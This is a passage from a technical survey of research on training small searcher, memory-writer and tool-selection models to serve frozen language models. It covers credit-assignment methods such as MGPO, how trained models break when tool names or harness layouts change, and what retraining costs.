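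The evidence on the reasoning role is less clear. Giving the trained model control of the reasoning added 11 to 22 points of exact match, even when the passages stayed fixed. The results that Chandradevan and colleagues describe under a more lenient metric concern the answer role, so it is unclear how much of this gain would remain under that metric. The two papers also define "search" differently. In *s3*, the searcher plans what to look for, writes the query, picks the useful passages and decides when to stop. *CO-GRAFT* counts the planning as reasoning, along with making sense of the passages and some of the formatting.

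A developer who freezes the answering model mostly loses exact wording in the answers, which matters if a program will compare them with a fixed string and much less if a person will read them. Training only the searcher gives a modest gain of about 5 points over a prompted model of the same size. The gains of 20 to 30 points in exact match that papers report for training one model end to end are a poor guide to the gain from training only the searcher.

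### Crediting a rewrite for what it adds

Training a writer to serve a frozen reader raises the credit problem described earlier, because a good answer may not depend on the latest note. *Learning What to Remember* (Tang, Liu and Sarabi, 2026) addresses this with Memory Gain Policy Optimization (MGPO), in which the reader answers the same question twice, once with the memory from before a rewrite and once with the memory from after it.

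The task is to list the methods, datasets, tasks and metrics behind the results in a scientific paper and say which belong together. A program splits the paper into chunks of 1,024 tokens. After each chunk, the writer, Qwen3 8B, replaces the whole memory with a new version of at most 256 tokens. The frozen reader, Qwen3 14B, receives one chunk and the memory and extracts what it can from them. The memory helps because a paper may name a dataset on the first page and the method that used it several pages later.

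Let F(t, j) be the reader's score on chunk j when it has the memory as it stood after rewrite t. With N chunks, the gain of rewrite t is

MG(t) = Σ [F(t, j) − F(t−1, j)], summed over j = t to N

The table uses an invented paper with three chunks as an example. Each row is a version of the memory, and each number is the reader's score on a chunk.

| Memory given to the reader | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 |
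|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After rewrite 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| After rewrite 2 | – | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| After rewrite 3 | – | – | 0.5 |

- Rewrite 1 gains (0.2 − 0.2) + (0.5 − 0.2) + (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.7.
- Rewrite 2 gains (0.5 − 0.5) + (0.6 − 0.6) = 0.
- Rewrite 3 gains 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, because it dropped something useful.

In normal use the reader has the latest memory for each chunk, so it scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. Rewarding each rewrite with the score that followed it would give the least to the first rewrite, the only useful one, and 0.5 to the second, which changed nothing. The gains add up to 0.6, the difference between the reader's total score with the memory (1.2) and without it (0.6).

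Later rewrites build on earlier ones, so the training signal for each rewrite is its own gain plus the gains of all that follow. In the example, the signals are 0.6, −0.1 and −0.1. The trainer then subtracts the usual signal for a rewrite at that position and divides by a typical spread. The result replaces the advantage in the clipped objective that PPO and GRPO use.

Tang and colleagues prove that, before this last adjustment, the method has the same goal as rewarding the plain scores. The signal equals the sum of the remaining plain scores minus what the old memory would have scored on the same chunks. The old memory's score is fixed before the writer produces the new version, so subtracting it removes noise without favoring one version over another on average. In a test on the untrained writer, the subtraction reduced the variance of the weight updates by 25% (95% interval, 6% to 43%).

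The untrained writer made the reader worse. With no memory, the reader's F1 score was 40.0 for entities and 18.0 for the relations between them. The scores fell to 37.8 and 15.5 with the untrained writer's memory, and rose to 51.3 and 26.5 with the trained writer's. Training also shortened the average memory from 202 tokens to 43. Wang and colleagues' writer, trained with a reward for answers and only a slight penalty for length, instead learned to keep about twice as much as before. One likely reason for the difference is that Tang and colleagues' score falls whenever clutter in the memory leads the reader to extract something false.

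The gain was much smaller on website privacy policies, which the writer had not trained on. The entity score rose from 38.4 with the untrained writer to 39.2 with the trained one, and the relation score from 21.3 to 22.9. The method also requires a list of what the reader should find in each chunk. Tang and colleagues took this list from existing annotations of the papers, but a personal assistant's conversations don't come with one.

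### One writer and six readers

Tang and colleagues then paired the same trained writer with six readers. They also trained a single 8-billion-parameter model to both write and read the memory. Each cell shows the F1 score without memory, then with it.

| Reader | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained jointly with its writer, 8B | 44.7 → 44.9 | 17.5 → 20.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, frozen | 34.3 → 44.5 | 12.8 → 20.4 |
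| Qwen3 14B, frozen (used in training) | 40.0 → 51.3 | 18.0 → 26.5 |
| Qwen3 32B, frozen | 45.2 → 50.7 | 21.5 → 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, frozen | 34.5 → 41.5 | 12.9 → 18.3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, frozen | 39.3 → 42.0 | 17.1 → 19.3 |
| Phi-4 14B, frozen | 38.3 → 46.6 | 15.2 → 23.7 |

The two 8-billion-parameter Qwen readers score almost the same on entities, at 44.9 and 44.5. Joint training made the model much better at extracting information without any memory, and adding memory then raised its entity score by almost nothing. The frozen reader reached about the same final performance with the separate writer. A developer using the separate writer can then switch to the 14-billion-parameter reader and gain about 6 points on each score. With the joint model, the same change would require retraining.

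All six readers improved, but the gains range from 2.7 points on entities for Mistral Nemo to 11.3 for Qwen3 14B, the model used in training. The writer may have adapted somewhat to Qwen3 14B, or Nemo may be worse at using notes of any kind. Training a separate writer for Nemo would distinguish these explanations, but the experiment didn't do this.

The training took 26.9 GPU-hours. A version that used groups of eight attempts, as GRPO does, took 142.0 and scored lower (45.5 for entities and 20.1 for relations). The advantage depends on short documents, because every version of the memory is tested on every later chunk, so the number of reader calls grows with the square of the document's length. Tang and colleagues estimate that their method needs more compute than the grouped version beyond about 16,000 tokens. The method adds no compute when the writer is used after training.

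### A writer that revises its own training

*MemRSI* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ended up with a similar rule for credit, although it didn't start with one. Its writer, Qwen3.5 9B, keeps a structured memory of long conversations that include images, and a frozen model of the same size answers from that memory. The researchers first trained the writer with example transcripts and GRPO until it stopped improving. The writer then received a report on its failures and proposed a change to the training setup. The program trained the writer further under the change, and kept the change only if a validation score rose.

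The first accepted change replaced one reward per session with separate credit for each add, update or delete, measured by replaying the session without that operation. The second measured the credit on the final memory instead of immediately after the session, which produced the largest gain. Four accepted changes raised the score on Mem-Gallery, the main benchmark, from 85.6 to 88.0. The same writer's score fell to 84.4 after the same amount of extra training under the original setup. This result and MGPO both suggest that training a writer depends heavily on measuring each edit's contribution, and on measuring it late enough.

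Changing the memory layout lowered the score by 4.6 points because the writer had to relearn how to handle the new structure. The writer therefore depends on its storage format, even though the reader can be replaced.

Four answering models, two from the Qwen family and one each from the GPT and Claude families, scored 3.8 to 6.3 points higher with the trained writer's memory than with the untrained writer's. But on questions that the conversations couldn't answer, where the right response was to decline, the score fell from 90.5 to 86.9 after training. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the answering model using information that looks relevant, which a fuller memory contains more often.

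### Planning searches, arranging memories and describing tools

*AI-SearchPlanner* (Mei, Yang and Chen, 2025) trained a Qwen2.5 7B planner to run searches for a frozen Qwen3 32B model. The planner passes on its whole record of reasoning, queries and results, whereas the searcher in *s3* passes on only the passages it selected. The reward also covers every question, including those the frozen model can already answer. A correct answer earns 1.5 if the frozen model would have failed without the planner and 1.0 if it would have succeeded. A wrong answer earns 0.5 if the frozen model would have failed without the planner and 0 if it would have succeeded. A language model also rates the search process, which adds at most 0.5 to the reward.

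Training improved the planner only when the reward included a comparison with what the frozen model could do alone. Average accuracy over seven question sets was 0.539 with one plain search, 0.547 with the untrained planner and 0.597 with the trained one. When Mei and colleagues removed the comparison and rewarded only correct answers, the trained planner scored 0.506, worse than using no planner. With the comparison, training raised accuracy by 0.05, about as much as Jiang and colleagues found for their searcher.

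The planner also worked with answering models it had not trained with, and the size of the gain depended on how much the answering model already knew.

| Answering model | One plain search | With the planner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.457 | 0.554 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3 32B (used in training) | 0.539 | 0.597 | 0.058 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.535 | 0.610 | 0.075 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.620 | 0.648 | 0.028 |

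DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.615 without search, so it probably had many of these Wikipedia facts in its weights. A planner therefore has little to add on these questions, and would have more to add if the answers were in a store of private notes.

*MEMCOMPOSER* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model for the step between searching and answering. The frozen model is an agent that handles simulated customer-service requests, and its memory holds records of past attempts, each with a review of what went right or wrong. An ordinary similarity search returns ten records, and the trained model, called the composer, decides which of them the agent sees and in what order. The composer's reward is the agent's success rate over several tries at the task, minus small penalties for choosing too many records or breaking the output format.

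With Qwen3 4B as the agent, average success across three kinds of customer service was 33.5% without memory, 42.7% when the untrained model chose the records and 50.8% with the trained composer. Training led the composer to select more records (3.73 on average instead of 2.52) and to favor successful attempts less, since a record of a failure can still show the agent which operation it needs. Success fell by 3.8 to 8.5 percentage points when Xie and colleagues kept the composer's chosen records but reordered them by fixed rules, such as most similar first.

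They also trained a composer for each of two agents, which allowed something close to a full swap test. On retail tasks with Ministral 3 8B as the agent, the composer trained for that agent reached 75.0%, the composer trained for Qwen3 4B reached 70.6%, and the untrained selector reached 64.4%. By the earlier measure of retained performance, the transferred composer kept (70.6 − 64.4) / (75.0 − 64.4), or about 0.6 of the benefit of training. On a stricter score, the share of tasks solved in all four tries, the transferred composer did slightly better than the one trained for the agent (50.0% against 47.5%). There were only 40 tasks, so that difference is a single task, and the ratio of 0.6 is uncertain as well.

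The composer also worked with memories that other agents had written. When stronger models, up to GPT-5.4, wrote the memories, showing the Qwen3 4B agent the five most similar ones gave little improvement on retail tasks. With no further training, the composer raised the share of tasks solved in all four tries by an average of 9.1 points over that method.

In *GRPO-Trained Memory Policies for Few-Shot Function Calling*, Florez applies the same division of labor to learning new tools. A controller with 200 million parameters reads a few demonstrations of a tool, writes a compact description to an external store, and later retrieves the entries that a request needs. It also records how calls have failed. Llama 3.1 8B, which makes the calls, stays frozen. Given five demonstrations of each new tool, this system beat supervised fine-tuning of the whole Llama model while training one-fortieth as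 many parameters and using a tenth of the tokens at inference. When Florez also updated the Llama model's weights, accuracy improved on tools like those in training but fell on new ones. This is a direct argument for freezing the larger model if a developer expects to add tools.

### What the second model costs

This approach runs two models instead of one. In *s3*, a question can take three rounds with the searcher before the answering model starts. Mei and colleagues' planner averaged 2.26 rounds. A very small bonus for searching less cut this to 1.89 and slightly improved accuracy, to 0.606. A bonus 25 times larger made the planner search exactly once for every question, and accuracy fell to 0.510, below that of one plain search with no planner. The small model offsets some of the extra computation by screening the text. The selection step in *s3* cut the number of tokens the answering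 model had to read by a factor of 2.6 to 4.2, which saves more when that model is expensive.

Both the model being trained and the frozen model must be in memory during training. Jiang and colleagues used one of their five GPUs for the frozen model, and Tang and colleagues kept their reader, which was nearly twice the size of their writer, loaded throughout.

The answering model must also be able to use what it receives. Jiang and colleagues warn that better passages may not help a weak model, and Mistral Nemo's small gain from Tang and colleagues' notes may be an example. Liu and colleagues found the same limit when they trained a 27-billion-parameter writer. Its gain over the untrained version was twice as large with a 27-billion-parameter reader as with the 9-billion-parameter one, so the smaller reader was missing much of what the memory held.

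Xie and colleagues tested only agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They leave open whether a leading commercial model, which can judge ten records for itself, would gain as much from a separate composer.

In *s3*, the answering model also gets the passages only once, after the searcher ends the search, and cannot get more if they are insufficient. A single model that searches and answers can search again if information turns out to be missing while it is writing the answer. Chandradevan and colleagues found that a fixed number of searches did about as well as learned stopping, which suggests that current training rarely teaches models to judge well when to search again. If better training changes that, a separate searcher will be less appealing.

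## What happens when the interface, the store or the task changes

The trained searchers and writers described in the last section remained mostly effective when a different model used their results to answer. Changing other parts of a memory system after training can hurt performance much more. In one test, renaming two actions without changing what they did cut a trained model's score by more than 90%.

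### Why training rewards a familiar name

In a hypothetical training setup, the prompt describes a tool called `search_memory` that searches the user's notes. A model can get its training reward by reading the tool descriptions and choosing the tool that fits, or by writing `search_memory` whenever the user refers to the past. Both habits produce the same calls on every training question, so the reward doesn't favor the first. They produce different calls when the developer renames the tool `find_notes`, or keeps `search_memory` for an old archive and adds a new tool for current notes.

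*One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) treats this as shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that happens to work throughout its training data. A tool's position in the list can also be a cue. An ordinary test set won't reveal the problem because it keeps the interface the same.

### Renamed and merged tools

AgentLM-7B is an open model fine-tuned on records of agents completing tasks. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it acts through two commands, "search" and "click". When Tajdini and colleagues renamed these "find" and "press", the model's reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5. When they swapped the two names, so that each suggested the other action, the reward was zero.

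Models trained by reinforcement learning can handle renamed tools and still fail when the tools are reorganized. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use 13 tools in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The model moved around with calls such as `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. They then tested it on two revised sets of tools, with the prompt updated to match. The milder revision renamed every tool and argument, so the same call became `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`. The stronger revision also merged the 13 tools into five, and the call became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`.

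The whole experiment was repeated with each of three harnesses, which gave the model different amounts of information. The table shows how the merger affected models trained with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps.

| Information from the harness, in training and testing | Fall in success, points | Calls in an invalid format |
|---|---|---|
| One-line tool descriptions | 47.8 | 81.2% |
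| One-line descriptions, and the currently valid tools at every step | 45.2 | 75.1% |
| Full descriptions, the valid tools, and the object the model is carrying | 17.3 | 4.3% |

The model trained with one-line descriptions had adapted to the renaming, but after the merger it wrote calls such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`, which belonged to neither set of tools. With GRPO, the same setup scored 2.7% on the merged tools, compared with 13.5% for the untrained model, so its retained performance, as defined earlier, was negative.

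Showing the valid tools at every step made little difference by itself. The third harness adds full descriptions of when each tool works and how it combines with the others. Plausibly, a model learns to read descriptions when they contain useful information. Kim and colleagues didn't test the descriptions separately from the note about the carried object, so this explanation is a guess. The game's simulator supplies the list of valid tools, and an ordinary application may have no way to compute one.

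The training method seems to matter too. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 examples about places and simple calculations, one by supervised fine-tuning and one by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In one test they kept a familiar tool name but changed its description to forbid using the tool. In another they replaced the names with random identifiers such as `Tool_2A3D`. The supervised model called wrong tools much more often than the GRPO model. The proposed reason is that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to link a name to the situations in which it appeared, while reinforcement learning penalizes calls that ignore what the tool does.

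On the test with the forbidden tool, the supervised model's accuracy after 800 steps was 50.4 points below the baseline for unchanged tasks, compared with 29.8 points below for the untrained model. Lv and colleagues report that robustness declined as training went on, though on this test the gap was largest early, at 67.7 points after 200 steps. Models trained by either method handled small syntax changes, such as `args` in place of `arguments`. They failed badly when the order of dependence between two tools was reversed from training, because they had learned a sequence of actions and kept to it even though the documentation described the new order.

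### Training against the shortcut

Function masking replaces tool and argument names with random strings during training to make the model rely on the descriptions, but it leaves other cues, such as the order of the tools, in place. Tajdini and colleagues trained one model with neutral names and one near-duplicate tool in each example, without shuffling the tool list. The model chose correctly 70.8% of the time when the right tool came first, and 16.5% when a costlier equivalent came first.

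Multi-interface training varies names, order and available tools from one example to the next. But it scores each version separately, so a model can fit all of the versions and still fail on a new kind of change. Their method, Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), compares the model's choices across versions:

1. A program replaces every tool name with a neutral identifier such as `function_01` and leaves the descriptions alone.
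2. It builds a second version with new identifiers in a new order. Each tool also gets an inferior twin, whose description calls it slower or deprecated, or whose arguments lack one that the task needs.
3. Training penalizes the model for choosing differently in the two versions.

The program built both versions, so it knows which tools are equivalent. If p(a) is the probability of action a in the first version and q(a) its probability in the second, the penalty at one decision is

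Σ q(a) ln [q(a) / p(a)], summed over all tools and the option of making no call

Suppose the model chooses the first tool, the second tool or no call with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first version and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in the second. The penalty is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.11. It would be 0 if the probabilities matched. One part of the penalty compares the versions using the same response with only the names changed. Another compares the model's average choices when it responds to each version separately, because extra tools can require different reasoning.

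The main experiment trained two small Qwen models on 3,920 examples with GRPO and tested them on 2,501 questions from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. The tests covered 13 kinds of change absent from training. Some introduced typos or distracting tools. Others added a cheaper or faster tool that did the same job, making the tool with the familiar name the worse choice. The table gives the percentage of fully correct calls.

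| Model and training | Original tools | Typos and distractors | Better tool added, user asks for it | Better tool added, no request | Mean of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 63.7 | 59.9 | 24.2 | 17.7 | 33.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.3 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 40.6 |
| Multi-interface training | 74.0 | 71.5 | 51.5 | 39.6 | 54.2 |
| CIPR | 74.9 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 42.3 | 56.1 |
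| Qwen3.5 4B, untrained | 84.2 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 55.3 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 60.2 | 76.4 |
| Multi-interface training | 84.8 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 70.7 | 79.7 |
| CIPR | 85.0 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 73.0 | 80.7 |

The paper's abstract reports a loss of nearly 25% under unfamiliar interfaces and a 10.5% recovery with CIPR, but results differed greatly between the two models. After ordinary training, the older 3-billion-parameter model lost 32.7 points on average and the newer model lost 8.4. Most of the loss came from the added tools, while typos and distractors accounted for less than 2 points in either model.

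The consistency penalty is the smallest source of CIPR's gains. For the 3-billion-parameter model, CIPR beat ordinary training by 15.5 points on the changed interfaces. Of those points, 8.9 came from showing the ordinary model neutral names with no new training, 4.7 from training on varied interfaces and 1.9 from the penalty. For the newer model, neutral names alone lowered the score by 3.0 points, varied training raised it by 6.3 and the penalty added 1.0. The penalty's contribution is uncertain because each score has a margin of error of up to 2 points and each configuration was trained only once. The column without a request is also debatable as a test of robustness, because a user who states no preference hasn't said that the cheaper tool is the right one.

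CIPR also relies on an adapter program that stays in place after training. It renames incoming tools to neutral identifiers and translates the model's calls back. On questions asking for a cheaper or faster tool, with the tools in their original order, the trained model scored 60.5% with the adapter and 28.7% when it saw the real names. The model still favored familiar names after training, and the adapter hid those names from it. On the multi-turn customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, CIPR's score fell the least when interfaces changed, but the ordinarily trained model with the original names scored higher both before and after the changes.

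Similar training made AgentLM-7B less sensitive to renaming. Tajdini and colleagues trained it to match its own original behavior under neutral and relabeled names. Its WebShop reward with the names "find" and "press" rose from 5.5 to 76.0, but it still scored zero with the exchanged names.

Models trained by supervised fine-tuning cope much better with changes to their tools when the training examples are varied. Lv and colleagues altered 30% of their training transcripts by rewording tool names and descriptions, inserting unexpected results or adding errors that no tool could fix. After 800 steps, this reduced the number of points lost on the forbidden-tool test from 50.4 to 4.1. Rewording alone reduced it to 14.9.

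### When a better interface scores worse at first

A fall in the score after a swap shows that the trained model and the new interface fit badly. The new interface may still be the better one. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, separated these possibilities using small web tasks for which they could compute the best possible behavior exactly. They write

return = ceiling − mismatch

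The return is the model's average reward minus a penalty for departing from the untrained model's behavior. The ceiling is the best return any model could get with a given harness, and the mismatch is how far this model's return falls below the ceiling because its choices differ from the best model's. Training with a fixed harness can reduce only the mismatch, while a new harness can change both the ceiling and the mismatch.

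They first changed only how the harness presented the task to a trained Qwen3.5-2B, so the ceiling stayed the same.

| Presentation | States where the model's first choice changed | Mismatch | Return | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0% | 0.015 | 0.423 | 85.0% |
| Observation fields in reverse order | 52.0% | 0.484 | −0.046 | 19.2% |
| Menu of actions as a list | 9.2% | 0.023 | 0.415 | 86.0% |
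| Action codes shifted | 27.7% | 0.148 | 0.289 | 57.1% |

In every row, the mismatch and the return add up to about 0.438, the ceiling. Reversing the fields made the model fail on most tasks, even though it moved the task instruction, the page state and the available actions without changing their wording. A developer who tidies up a prompt's layout could cause the same kind of failure.

In the other experiment, a new harness let the model execute two clicks in one decision. This slightly raised the best achievable performance, but the trained model succeeded less often when it switched to the new harness. Mu and colleagues then gave two copies of the model the same amount of further training, one with each harness. The copy trained with the new harness ended up better than both the original model and the copy trained with the old one.

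In an invented example, the old harness has a ceiling of 0.44 and the model has a mismatch of 0.02, so the return is 0.42. The new harness has a ceiling of 0.47, but the mismatch rises to 0.15 and the return drops to 0.32. With further training, the return passes its old value once the mismatch falls below 0.05, which is the rise in the ceiling (0.03) plus the old mismatch (0.02). If the mismatch gets back to 0.02, the return is 0.45.

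Mu and colleagues adapted the model to nine harness changes that lowered its return at first but could still raise it in theory. All seven changes that raised the ceiling (the highest achievable return) ended up ahead of the starting point, and the two that lowered it produced no gain. Ceilings and mismatches measured in advance predicted the order of eight of the gains almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.95), but the size of the initial drop was a poor predictor (0.17). A developer who compares the old and new interfaces without retraining, and keeps whichever scores higher, may therefore discard the better one. Nobody can compute the ceiling exactly for real memory systems, so the practical test is to train the model briefly with the new interface.

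A little extra training may not fully adapt a model to a new harness. Kim and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter model trained with one-line descriptions and gave it 20% more training with the fullest harness. Its score rose from 67.6 to 75.9, still 6.2 points short of a model that had trained with that harness from the start.

### Memory tools the model already knows

If models depend so heavily on their interface, one option is to choose an interface they already know before memory training. Luo and colleagues tested this in Coding Agent Memory Gym, their set of long tasks. The harness clears the context when it fills up, so the model has to save what it will need. They compared ordinary shell commands on files with the six dedicated memory tools of AgeMem, the system from *Agentic Memory*. The table gives average success for Qwen3.5-4B and the share of late training episodes in which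 the model saved, retrieved and then used something.

| Memory interface and training | Average success | Saved, retrieved and used |
|---|---|---|
| Files, no training | 17.4% | – |
| Six AgeMem tools, trained the same way as files | 25.3% | 0% |
| Six AgeMem tools, AgeMem's own training method | 38.7% | 14.1% |
| Files, with edits through one unfamiliar patch tool | 48.6% | 15.6% |
| Files, through shell commands | 54.4% | 20.9% |

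The main comparison, 54.4% against 25.3% for AgeMem, puts AgeMem at a disadvantage because both interfaces were trained with the task reward alone, without AgeMem's staged training or its extra rewards for good memory use. Restoring AgeMem's method recovered 13.4 of the 29.1 points and left a gap of 15.7. Nearly half of the difference therefore came from how the model learned to use the tools.

Training the model to use AgeMem's six tools with the task reward alone lowered its success on research tasks from 36.7% to 28.1%. The model has to shorten its own context by calling a tool, and in 33 of the 128 test episodes it didn't make the call in time, which ended the episode early.

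### Surprisal as an explanation

The proposed cause is that dedicated tools are less probable text for the untrained model. Luo and colleagues measured this as surprisal, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of a call:

surprisal = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token), for a call of n tokens

The untrained model scored equivalent calls in three forms. A surprisal of 0 means the model was certain of every token. If it gives each token a probability of one half, the surprisal is 0.69.

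| Operation | Shell command on files | AgeMem tools, AgeMem's format | AgeMem tools, standard call format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 1.193 | 1.398 | 1.359 |
| Retrieve | 0.076 | 0.474 | 0.560 |
| Revise | 0.252 | 0.272 | 0.245 |
| Remove | 0.272 | 0.334 | 0.255 |

For retrieval, the log-probability gap is about 0.4 per token, so if both calls had 30 tokens, the dedicated tool's call would be about 150,000 times less probable. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model already shows occasionally. The model rarely tried the six tools during training, and 49 of its 53 attempts had the wrong format.

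When Luo and colleagues renamed the shell tool in the test described earlier, surprisal barely changed. An odd name therefore makes little difference when the prompt introduces it and the underlying call is familiar, which counts against the objection that the dedicated tools just have strange names. The test used only the untrained model, so it doesn't show that a model trained with the shell tool would still work well if the tool were renamed afterwards. AgentLM-7B's collapse on WebShop is a reason to doubt that it would.

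The surprisal figures don't fully explain the results either. In the standard call format, revising and removing entries with AgeMem's tools was no more surprising than with shell commands. The patch tool gives cleaner evidence because it changed only how the model edited files. Success was 5.8 points lower with it, and 11.7% of the trained model's responses were still in a format the program couldn't read. Five training runs of the shell version had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so a 5.8-point gap from a single run is suggestive but not conclusive.

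The November 2026 sequel, *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result with a different training method, on-policy distillation. A larger frozen model, the teacher, scores every token that the smaller model, the student, writes. The training signal is ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability), with no task reward. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the signal is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely.

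With a 27-billion-parameter teacher and files as memory, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 64.6% on a revised set of tasks, compared with 45.3% untrained and 54.2% after the first study's reinforcement learning. Replacing files with six dedicated tools, or with a protocol for summarizing the context, lowered the score by 16 to 17 points, removing most of the gain over the untrained student. Files suited both models better than the dedicated tools did. Memory operations made up 21.6% of the student's actions with files and 7.8% with the tools. The teacher correctly distinguished notes about the current task from notes about other tasks 76.5% of the time with files and 70.0% with the tools.

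The untrained Qwen3.5-4B solved 11.6% of the shopping sessions in the first study and 77.3% in the second. The second study revised both the reward and the tool format. An untrained model can't benefit from a new reward, so the new format probably caused much of the rise, though other changes to the environment may have helped. Reinforcement learning's advantage over no training shrank from 37 points to 9. The comparison is loose because the second study also had a different mix of tasks and half as many training updates. Still, the first study's training may have partly taught the model to work around an awkward interface.

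### A different store

Evidence on search engines comes from a related problem, finding the right tools in a collection too large for the context. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to do this. The model splits a request into steps and describes each step in a short phrase. A search engine returns up to 15 candidate tools for each phrase, and the model picks one. A memory search works in much the same way, with notes in place of tool descriptions.

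The researchers trained the models with BM25, a standard keyword search, then replaced it with COLT, an embedding-based search engine that its developers had trained on this collection. Success rose at all three model sizes with no retraining of the models. Training had rewarded the models for phrases that led BM25 to rank the right tool near the top. They could have learned to write phrases that worked only with BM25, but their phrases evidently worked with COLT too.

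Zhou and colleagues didn't train a model with COLT, so it is unclear how well their model uses COLT compared with one trained with it. COLT also returned the same kind of text as the original engine, a list of tool descriptions. An engine that returned longer passages or a different layout would change the interface as well, and the field-order experiment shows the effect such a change can have. The harness also discards candidates below a fixed BM25 score. Different engines usually score on different scales, so a developer who switched engines would normally have to reset that threshold.

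The layout of the store is harder to change. In Coding Agent Memory Gym, the harness requires the model to save its progress in one file of limited size whenever it clears the context, but the model may also keep other notes. When Luo and colleagues restricted the trained model to the single file, its success on the shopping tasks fell from 97.1% to 0% because it kept trying to write the other notes. A model trained under the restriction learned to put everything in the one file and averaged 41.8% over all the tasks.

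### A different task

Models' skills in choosing and searching carry over fairly well to new material. Zhou and colleagues trained their models on ToolBench G3, a collection of 1,419 tools, and tested them on four other collections. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the 8-billion-parameter model chose exactly the right tools, along with the best result from several ways of prompting Llama 4 Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters.

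| Collection | Qwen3 8B, untrained | Qwen3 8B, trained on ToolBench G3 | Llama 4 Maverick, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 | 20.5 | 41.5 | 30.6 |
| ToolBench G2 | 11.2 | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| Gorilla | 8.0 | 29.9 | 16.0 |
| CRAFT | 53.4 | 69.0 | 47.9 |
| TaskBench | 55.3 | 72.8 | 80.6 |

Training added 21 points on the collection it used and 15 to 22 points on the others. Most of the gain that transferred came from the first stage, in which the model learned to imitate transcripts from Llama 4 Maverick. The reinforcement learning that followed added 5.3 points on that collection and 1.9 to 6.8 on the others. On TaskBench, whose tasks need several tools from unfamiliar fields, the prompted large model still did better. Zhou and colleagues conclude that splitting a request into steps takes some knowledge of the field, while choosing among candidates does not.

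Training on a narrow task carries over less well, and how much less depends on the harness. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on chores that involve moving two objects. The model then solved 28.8% of all chores with one-line tool descriptions and 73.4% with the fullest harness. On chores that involve cooling something, it solved 0% and 51.4%, respectively.

Most of the evidence on memory policies comes from tests that change the task but keep the interface fixed. Yan and colleagues' models, trained on LoCoMo conversations, usually improved on LongMemEval too. Luo and colleagues' file-trained models did better on outside benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 7.6% to 15.8% and the 9-billion-parameter model from 14.8% to 27.6%. The sequel's 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.9 points on each of two newer benchmarks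 for command-line and software work.

Better memory can explain only part of these gains. The harness cleared the context less than once per SWE-bench task on average, so many tasks hardly needed the memory. The untrained models also had automatic summaries instead of files. Memory clearly matters in the tasks the model trained on. Average success fell by 14.1 points when Luo and colleagues emptied the model's saved files at the first clearing of the context, and by 11.5 points when they substituted notes from another task.

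### What a developer can still replace

The swaps that went well kept the model's input text much as it had been in training. Examples are new facts in the same database, a better search engine that returns the same kind of list, and a new frozen answering model. The training data also has to vary enough that the model can't succeed by memorizing it, as the lookup models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts did.

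Training ties a model most closely to its interface, but the translating code described earlier can often hide an interface change from the model. Every call in the 13-tool version of ALFWorld has an exact equivalent among the five merged tools, so such code would have left the model nothing to adapt to. CIPR's adapter translates names in this way.

If a new interface adds batched clicks, translating the model's old-format calls would limit its performance to what the old interface allowed. Further training is then worth considering, even if the model scores worse with the new interface at first.

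## What the training costs and how often it must be repeated

When a change to a memory system makes a trained model worse, the developer can retrain the model. Whether the developer can afford this depends on how much retraining costs and how often such changes happen. The cost includes data, generating and scoring the model's attempts at the tasks, and the tuning and failed runs that come before a successful one.

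### Questions, answers and example transcripts

Reinforcement learning needs only questions with answers, but questions that take several searches are scarce. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, call human annotation of such questions prohibitively expensive and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write them from Wikipedia documents. Each question had a target of three to seven searches, and a search agent built on the same model tried to answer it four times. A question passed if at least one attempt reached the intended answer and no successful attempt used fewer searches than the target.

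Only 18% of first drafts passed, partly because the search agent could often combine two planned searches into one. After up to three rounds in which the writing model was given the failed attempts and revised its question, 50% passed. Generating new questions for three rounds instead reached 47%, so most of the improvement came from the extra attempts. One question could therefore take four drafts and 16 attempted answers before it was used for training.

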